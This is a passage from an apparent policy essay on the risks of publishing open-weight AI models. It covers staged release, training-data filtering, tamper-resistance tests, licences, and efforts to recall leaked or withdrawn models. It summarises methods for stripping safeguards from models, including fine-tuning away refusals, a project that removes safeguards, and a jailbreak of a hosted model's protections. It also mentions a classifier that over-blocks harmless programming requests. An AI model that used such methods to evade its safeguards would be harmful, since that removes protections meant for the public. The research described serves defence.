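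A rule that let any holder veto a release would cause the opposite error. With the same 10% chance of misjudgement, at least one of the ten would wrongly block a beneficial release 65% of the time. National laws do not remove the problem either, because the country that views a release most favourably can permit what the others forbid. Bostrom and colleagues give an example of voluntary restraint that worked. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and they kept to the pause until participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines. Unlike those microbiologists, who shared a profession and a country, AI developers are competing companies in several countries.

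The paper also considers whether conformity would have prevented some good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have favoured Ellsberg. Their principle is weakest when the people who can act share an interest in secrecy, as companies that sell hosted models may.

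Theft and distillation are also ways around a withheld model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how fast different groups find such substitutes. If a group finds them at an average rate of λ per year, the capability that an immediate release adds for it by year t is:

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and the exponential term is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders such as small software teams. If the model is equally useful to both, then after a year a release adds about 39% of the model's full usefulness for the attackers and about 50% for the defenders, who would have waited longer for a substitute. But it adds nearly 100% for casual wrongdoers, who had no other route. If defenders would find substitutes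 faster than attackers, with rates of 1.5 and 0.2, the release adds only 22% for defenders and 82% for attackers.

Defenders can lack access to AI help when they need it, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. After an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of its systems, staff asked hosted commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Commey treats this as evidence about one incident only, and notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals occur or how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes.

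### Releasing in stages and tiers

A developer can learn from partial access before it gives up control. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. Because of concerns about misuse, it published smaller versions first and the largest 264 days after the announcement. In July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 only eleven days after opening hosted access.

Some developers may give defenders early access so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the model. Commey calculates the probability that a defender finishes in time as:

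μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative example, defenders put protection in place at a rate of 2.5 per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year. At these rates, a head start of 264 days would succeed about 66% of the time, and one of eleven days about 7%. If the rates were 0.5 for defenders and 4 for attackers, even an endless head start would succeed only one time in nine, because attackers would usually find a substitute before the protection was in place. Commey therefore recommends tying publication to completed work, such as tested fixes, instead of a date.

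Tse and colleagues sort release decisions into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone with ordinary documentation. It should restrict or stage the release of a model in the yellow zone, for example by hosting it first or limiting downloads to approved users, and suspend the release of a model in the red zone. To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it and what it enables, then compares the resulting danger with society's ability to withstand harm. No formula exists for this comparison, so the developer has to use judgement. It is also unclear whose resilience should count, since a published file reaches well-defended and poorly defended countries at the same time. The framework omits the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights makes it worse.

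The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened hosted access, and it published the weights once it had finished its evaluations. This shows that a leading open-weight developer can delay a release for safety reasons and still go ahead. But Z.ai helped write the framework, so the example cannot show how the zones would work for a developer that disagreed with them.

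*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would permit open release only with credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks, and it proposes that government AI safety institutes lead the work on thresholds. Most models would probably stay open. Approved researchers could download the weights of a model that is above the threshold but still valuable to science, under security rules like those of UK Biobank, a store of medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can work with the model without receiving the weights.

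The download option gives up more control than the sandbox because an approved researcher can pass the file on. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA 1, which Meta meant for selected users in 2023, as proof that such restrictions are hard to enforce. A sandbox avoids this risk but provides less of the privacy and independence that people want from open weights.

The three proposals fit together fairly well. Zhang's profiles specify the attacker in a test, Tse and colleagues' zones connect its result to a form of release, and the Centre for Future Generations would have someone other than the developer set the threshold. An outside threshold is useful because, as Commey notes, a developer's interests can distort the decision in either direction. A company that sells hosted access may withhold too much to protect its revenue, while one that wants to undercut a competitor may publish too much and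 leave others to bear the harm.

None of the proposals can bind a rival that ignores it. *Beyond the Binary* compares Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its hosted Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and two months later DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic was concerned about, so the example shows that developers apply different standards, but not that R1 was equally dangerous.

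### The case against precaution

Ben Brooks argues in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that caution about uncertain risks has serious drawbacks. If developers publish only models that lag behind their best ones, everyone who needs the best will have to rent it from a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism". Customers could not inspect these rented models for hidden faults, adapt them fully to their work, or be sure that their data stayed private. When he wrote, people had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

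Brooks would allow open release by default and restrict it only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. He points out that harm usually requires more than a model, so banks can block fraudulent payments and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers. He also argues that licensing and liability rules favour hosted models, because a developer that keeps control of its model can comply more easily. He thinks restrictions should rest on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. In August 2025, he thought that even the best models gave wrongdoers only negligible advantages.

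Later evidence makes that last claim harder to defend. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. But the tasks tested knowledge, and a person who knows more about a pathogen may still be unable to produce it. The point about other defences also remains sound, especially for models people have already downloaded.

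Özcan and colleagues offer what amounts to a reply in their article on whether open-weight models can be safe. They value open models for similar reasons, but fear that the danger may become clear only after a serious misuse, which could turn the public against openness altogether. Option value strengthens their argument against Brooks's demand for confident evidence before anyone restricts a model, because a developer can lift a restriction when the evidence improves but cannot undo a release. His best answer is that dependence can also be hard to reverse once companies and public services have built their work around a few providers. *Beyond the Binary* partly concedes this, accepting that some future models may be too capable for any safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

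In the invented example, if delay loses 10% of the benefit, releasing now is better than waiting only if the probability of the bad case is below about 3%, compared with the 20% assumed earlier. If the probability is 20%, releasing now is better only if delay loses more than 75% of the benefit. Brooks could be right about a particular model if either condition holds, but a general preference for openness does not establish either one.

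The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Brooks accepts that governments could require the most advanced developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a public institute and document their reasons. Özcan and colleagues want much the same evidence. If the evaluation was inconclusive, Brooks would let the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would have it wait.

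## Limits that stay with the copies

A developer can limit what copies of a published model will do, but only before the files go online. The filters and monitoring around a hosted model are not included with the weights, so a lasting limit has to be in the weights or in a rule that people have some reason to obey. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems and acknowledge that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard in a model's weights. The most a developer can do is make harmful changes difficult, so each measure has to be judged by what resources are needed to undo it and who has them.

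### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from a huge collection of text. Removing a subject from that text should keep the model from learning it, whereas training the model later to refuse questions about the subject leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the text for some of them.

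The filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list and passed the roughly 92% that contained too few of them. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to drop. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document that failed the first. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

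To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts from neighbouring subjects. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, against 25% for guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

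The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles also quickly undid those later methods, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A clinic that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to bring the dangerous knowledge back by accident.

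Filtering may not stop a determined attacker. The 305 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues say is not a large amount. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had a suitable dataset and knew how to use it. The dataset is probably the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make and contained only a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. They also kept private the text that their filter removed, and the protection from filtering depends partly on such text being hard to obtain.

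Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the missing data were easy to get. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on a public protein database, with and without viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of this loss was in one family, the retroviruses. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 on the most expensive measure. The cost rose with model size, but almost anyone could still afford it.

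Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. Computer security is an unsettled case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that nobody knows how much dangerous information a large model could infer from the harmless documents that a filter lets through.

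Unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents also removes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filter individual tokens and keep the rest of the document, which may preserve more of the good text.

### Supplying the missing knowledge again

Someone can also give a filtered model the missing information without further training, for example by having it read a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract accompanied the question, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones.

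A second defence, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. Filtered models with this added defence often failed to use the answer even when it was in the text they were given. But further training combined with the supplied text defeated every defence in the study.

The objection is strong, but it may prove less than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This reply is most convincing when one paper contains the whole answer, and less so when someone has to find, compare and combine many. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge but has a search engine would still be a worse assistant than a model that has the knowledge. According to Casper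 and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

### Training a model to resist changes

Most developers rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can train those refusals away. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods to make such safeguards harder to remove, and they often report that their methods survive thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones withstand only several hundred steps.

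Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test to settle such disagreements. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, searched for the most damaging settings of each, and scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the models answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything but be useless to a criminal. All 21 models reached at least 0.74, including five with special defences. The defence that lowered the worst score most, by 0.12, had also cut the model's score on a general-knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

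Most of these models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. One of them, after careful tuning, lowered a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength attack. It might still protect users who weaken a safeguard by accident.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a newer method that works better but does not solve the problem. It repeatedly simulates a long attack on the model, then trains the model to stay safe despite the attack. In the main experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the attacked model complied with 18% to 27% of harmful requests, depending on the test, compared with 39% to 59% after ordinary safety training. Most of this advantage disappeared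 with a different set of attack data, when the figures were 16% to 71% with PATCHER and 25% to 76% with ordinary safety training. The developer has to prepare for every set of data because the attacker chooses which one to use.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine resistance with filtering in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they also took one step in reverse on some of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

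| Weights in the model | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining raised the requirement about threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest. It also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. The trend with size is encouraging because real models are far larger. However, Kimi K3 has more than two thousand times as many weights as the largest model here, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. The 2.09 million tokens are still only about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training.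 They are also far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different subjects and different definitions of recovery, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

### The test of gpt-oss

Few developers report whether their safeguards survive tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documents for six families described choosing training data with safety in mind, none described training the model to resist tampering, and only those for gpt-oss included a test of how an attacker could modify the model. The other developers may have done more than they reported.

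OpenAI's researchers carried out that test before the release in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but who couldn't train an equal model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first trained it to stop refusing, which cut refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. Then they tried to make it as good as possible at biology and at computer attacks.

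The main comparison was with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

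Extra training on 264 practice challenges made little difference to the model's computer security skills. It still performed below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, as the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the altered model had not reached "High" in either field.

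The test also gave a less favourable result for filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that halving. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything on the subject, but it suggests that a milder filter may achieve very little.

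Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the documents that had been filtered out. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so gpt-oss may look more dangerous by comparison than it is. The test measured what attackers could do with the methods of August 2025, and those methods will improve while the published weights stay the same.

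METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. The main disagreement was about the threshold for "High" capability. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close the altered model came. METR also had no mandate to consider a better-funded group, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on.

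The exercise is still much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because the released model would have refused. However, OpenAI's attack measured a risk without making the copies of gpt-oss any safer, although a worse result might have stopped the release.

### Licences and gated downloads

A licence comes with the files and can forbid whatever the developer likes. To enforce it, the developer has to discover that someone is breaking the terms, identify them, and sue in a court whose orders they cannot ignore. Moonshot could do this with a large company that ignored Kimi K3's revenue condition, but not with a fraudster who runs a copy at home. Even a successful lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and someone planning a serious crime has little reason to worry about breach of contract.

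Better tracing methods might help people find copies. Researchers can test fairly easily whether one model descends from another, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole platform such as Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. A developer can also build a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights, but common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. No method works on a copy that its holder keeps entirely private.

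Licences therefore work best on people who were already fairly likely to behave well. They still have some value, because businesses and universities account for much of a model's legitimate use, and a clear prohibition gives a hosting company grounds to remove a modified version. But Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open-weight models use legal language that obstructs honest researchers who want to test their safeguards.

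With a gated download, the developer asks applicants who they are and what they want the model for, and sends the files only to those it approves. But an approved user then has the same files as the developer and can copy them for someone who never applied, and that person can run the model without further permission.

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people the developer approves. If each approved user independently has a one in a thousand chance of passing the file on, the probability of a leak is about 5% for 50 users and 63% for 1,000. A gate can therefore protect a short trial with a few carefully chosen laboratories, but it offers little protection for a general release to anyone with a university address. It also gives the developer a list of the first recipients, whom it can warn about faults. Putting a different watermark in each recipient's copy might also reveal who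 leaked it, unless someone had altered the weights enough to hide the watermark.

A stricter arrangement is for the developer to keep some of the model's layers on its own server, so that nobody can run the rest alone. But attackers can rebuild a small missing part fairly easily, and Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. The constant traffic between the two parts also slows the model down. A developer can also encrypt the weights so that they run only with its help, but so far this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. Neither arrangement is really an open-weight release, because the user still depends on the developer.

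### Publishing a smaller or weaker model

The remaining measure is to publish a less capable model. The tests of gpt-oss suggest that this limit is harder to remove than a refusal. OpenAI's researchers could get the model to answer almost anything, but extra training on computer attacks could not give it the general competence it lacked. An attacker who wants that competence may have to pay for something closer to training a new model.

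A small model is not necessarily weak, though. Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matched a far larger model, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training and longer reasoning can make a model perform well above its advertised level. A smaller model also runs on cheaper machines, so more people can misuse whatever ability it has. Developers therefore need to test the small version after tampering, as they would a large one.

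What counts as weak also changes. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach "High" capability. A developer that always publishes a model one step behind its best would then eventually publish a dangerous one, unless it also set an absolute limit on the published model's capabilities. If it keeps that limit while its hosted models improve, hospitals and researchers that need their own copy will fall further behind those that can rent the best model, which is the dependence Brooks objected to.

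## Trying to take back a published model

If the limits built into a model's weights fail, or the developer never built any, the remaining option is to try to remove the copies. A developer or an authority would usually start by taking down the official files, then ask hosting platforms to remove other people's copies. After that, it could revoke the licence, seek an order from a court or agency, and pursue copies on file-sharing networks and foreign websites, as well as modified versions. The developer can delete the official files without help, but every other step depends on other people, some of whom want to keep the model.

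### Deleting the official files

Deleting the official files takes minutes and stops new downloads from that page, but it has no effect on files that people already have.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it a few hours later. On Hugging Face's *WizardLM* page, the developers apologised, explained that they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required check for harmful output, and promised to release the model again once they had finished the testing. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, was already offering WizardLM-2 under another name.

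More than two years later, in July 2026, a re-upload of the larger published version was still online and had been downloaded 9,808 times in the previous month, according to Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page. Microsoft had acted about as quickly as any developer could, and nobody had opposed the withdrawal. The copies would have survived just as easily if WizardLM-2 had been dangerous, though the missed test does not show that it was.

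### Asking platforms to remove copies

A hosting platform can delete copies that other people uploaded, because it controls the servers. It has to find them first, and it needs a reason to act.

Meta got considerable cooperation after the leak of LLaMA, a language model it had shared with approved researchers in February 2023. In early March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the model on the forum 4chan. Meta did not deny the leak, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and began asking websites to take the model down. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta said that a GitHub repository called llama-dl hosted the model or helped people download it, and that most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) did the same. GitHub then removed the whole network of 403 repositories.

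One notice took down hundreds of public pages, but the model was already circulating elsewhere. CyberScoop reported that anyone could easily get it through several BitTorrent downloads, and that somebody had proposed adding a BitTorrent link to Meta's GitHub page. In July 2023, four months after the notice, Meta published a more capable successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Platforms may also disagree about whether a model should be removed. The company Runway published the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford University and the child-safety non-profit Thorn reported that offenders were using it to make images of child sexual abuse. In December, Stanford found that the model's training data had included such images. David Thiel, who wrote the December findings, told reporters that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions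 of it for download", which would leave it only in the least accessible parts of the internet (Fortune, 2023).

Runway deleted the model's official page on Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, more than eight months later. The company called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Evan Harris and David Willner had been asking companies why the model was still available, and they wrote in an essay that the AI Incident Database reproduces that their questions had probably prompted the deletion.

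Thiel's goal required every mainstream platform to act, and most did not. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) found no sign that GitHub or Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5. A community account on Hugging Face was offering the same model within nine days of Runway's deletion. Thorn also reported that, in the offender communities it studied, the most popular models for making abuse images were still versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people had trained further on adult sexual images.

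Civitai carried out a much larger removal in May 2025, when it banned models that imitate real people, most of them female celebrities, after long pressure from payment companies. It deleted at least 50,000. Users had started organising an archive before the announcement and then worked faster, using software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there under uninformative names, with a separate website for looking them up. Hugging Face had no rule expressly forbidding models of real people, and the copies were still online more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

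Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before deleting their models. Advance notice is fair to people who may lose their own work, but everyone else also learns from it which models to save. Microsoft gave no notice and lost control of WizardLM-2 anyway, so withholding notice helps only if few people have downloaded the model by the time the developer acts.

### Revoking the licence and getting an order

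Some licences cannot be revoked. Microsoft's researchers had released WizardLM-2 under Apache-2.0, which gives everyone a permanent and irrevocable right to copy and share the files on modest conditions. The people who uploaded it again were therefore acting within the licence.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) lets the company end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. The termination clause gives Meta no right to recall the model from users who have kept to the terms, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

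Meta also tried to enforce its rights over modified models. In May 2026, its representative sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes free software for removing models' safeguards. Heretic deleted all its modified Llama models, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which reposted the news from a Reddit forum. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* specifies that Heretic could delete models only from repositories it controlled. Both accounts are second-hand, but they describe a recall that succeeded on a small scale. The figures in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models with deliberately removed safeguards, suggest that by March 2026 Hugging Face had more than 3,000 repositories of such models derived from Llama, nearly all of them from other people.

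A person who obtains leaked weights has never agreed to a licence, so the developer must rely on another right, usually copyright. That copyright claim may be weak. On 31 March 2023, someone answered Meta's notice to GitHub with a *DMCA Counter Notification* (2023), arguing that LLaMA was not eligible for copyright, partly because Meta had trained it on publicly available data. Copyright normally protects what people create, and whether it also covers numbers that a training program produces is unsettled. A platform may obey a notice while that question is open, as GitHub did, because complying is cheaper than a lawsuit, but someone determined to keep the weights has more reason to contest the claim.

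A court or agency order is stronger than a request because ignoring it can bring fines or prison. It can compel a platform that has refused a request, or a company that would rather keep a useful model. But the authorities still have to find whoever holds the model, so public lawyers sometimes pursue services that use it instead. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites that used AI to create nude images of women and girls. Such sites have to advertise to attract customers, so investigators can find them far more easily than a file on somebody's disk. Closing a site stops its service but does not delete the model it used.

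### File-sharing networks, foreign mirrors and modified versions

BitTorrent has no central source to shut down, and each person who finishes downloading a file can keep supplying it to others. A developer can ask websites to delete links to the file, which makes it harder to find but doesn't stop the computers that are sharing it. To stop the sharing, someone would have to identify the users one by one and persuade or force each to stop.

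Foreign mirrors are copies on websites in other countries. Their operators can be contacted and asked to remove the copy, but they answer to their own country's courts. If that country considers the model harmless or useful, the request may fail.

Modified versions are hard even to recognise. Platforms can identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The researchers who studied Civitai had recorded the hash of each deleted model, which helped 404 Media find copies under new names. The archivists' website also accepts hashes, so people who want the models can use them too. However, changing a single weight gives the file a completely different hash. A search for the original hash of WizardLM-2 would therefore miss the compressed versions listed on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* page.

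10a Labs looked for modified models by searching for telltale words in their names and descriptions, then had a language model sort the results. The survey covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed versions of them, about 2.4 per original. This method would have missed models with uninformative names like those from Civitai, so the true numbers are probably higher.

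Only 24% of the people who removed safeguards also compressed and redistributed models. Deleting one person's original therefore leaves the versions that others made from it. But redistribution was concentrated, with three accounts having published 52% of the compressed versions. One of the three, with 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, although 10a Labs does not report who removed it or why. A platform could hide thousands of files by closing a few accounts, but to keep them hidden it would also need to remove the originals, because another user could compress those again.

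### How many copies survive

Suppose that n people hold a copy and that each deletes it with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that every copy disappears is:

P(no copies left) = qⁿ

The number of copies that will remain on average is:

n × (1 − q)

The table gives the results for two very obedient groups of holders.

| Holders | Chance that all copies vanish if each deletes with probability 99% | Copies left on average | Chance that all copies vanish if each deletes with probability 99.9% | Copies left on average |
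|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 10 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 100 | 1 in 22,000 | 10 |

For the developer to have an even chance of eliminating 1,000 copies, each holder would need to be about 99.93% likely to delete theirs. Hardly any request to the public gets that much cooperation. The developer also has to find the holders. If it finds 90% of them, and 99% of those delete their copies but nobody else does, only 89.1% of the copies are deleted (0.9 × 0.99) and about 109 of the 1,000 remain.

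The formula for complete removal assumes that holders decide independently, but they influence one another. In the extreme case where all 1,000 follow the same advice, the chance that every copy vanishes would be 99%. The average number left would still be ten, because all 1,000 copies would survive in the remaining 1% of cases. Holders can also influence one another to keep copies, as Civitai's users did when they organised an archive.

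Holders also differ in how willing they are to comply. If 990 of them are certain to delete and the other ten are certain to refuse, the average chance of deletion is still 99%, but complete removal is impossible. This split is probably closer to reality than a thousand identical holders, and the ten who refuse are likely to include anyone who wants the model for a crime.

A carmaker that gets back 990 of 1,000 faulty cars has removed about 99% of the danger, but if ten copies of a model remain, people can use them to make a thousand more. If the number of copies doubled every day, a single copy would become more than a thousand in ten days. One holder who is willing to share is therefore enough to restore the supply, so a recall that misses a few copies may only delay the model's spread. The recall can still reduce harm during that delay, or for longer if platforms keep removing new copies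 as they appear.

### A hosted model that its provider could switch off

The situation is different when nobody outside the developer has the weights, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a hosted model with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

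Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they connected, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Anthropic or a few large cloud companies ran the servers that handled every request, and these companies had addresses, contracts and strong reasons to obey. In the formula, n was very small and q was close to one. The shutdown required nothing from customers, who could not refuse it. This was a recall in the AI Act's sense, and Anthropic itself used the word when it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

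The recall was also reversible. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. Every user received the classifier as soon as the service returned, and nobody could keep using the old version. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

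Customers lost the model for 19 days, though Anthropic's other models kept working. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, companies had to find every internal tool and customer-facing service that called Fable 5, including those that selected the newest model automatically, and disable or redirect them. Before switching to another model, they might also have to repeat their own tests and check their promises to customers about data. American customers had to do this too, even though the order was aimed at foreigners.

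It is less clear how much danger the shutdown removed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its leading models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter had not explained its concern in detail. But if Anthropic was right, the order took an ability away from Fable 5's users but left it available to others, including people beyond the reach of any American order.

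The ease of recalling a hosted model is also a reason to want open weights. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as another attempt by the Trump administration to punish Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Whether or not they were right, a hosted model can be shut off as easily for a bad reason as for a good one. A business running a published model on its own machines would not have lost it that evening.

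### What removal achieves, and how to measure it

Platforms can still make a published model harder to get by removing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. These users may not know what a torrent is, or may give up when the first link fails.

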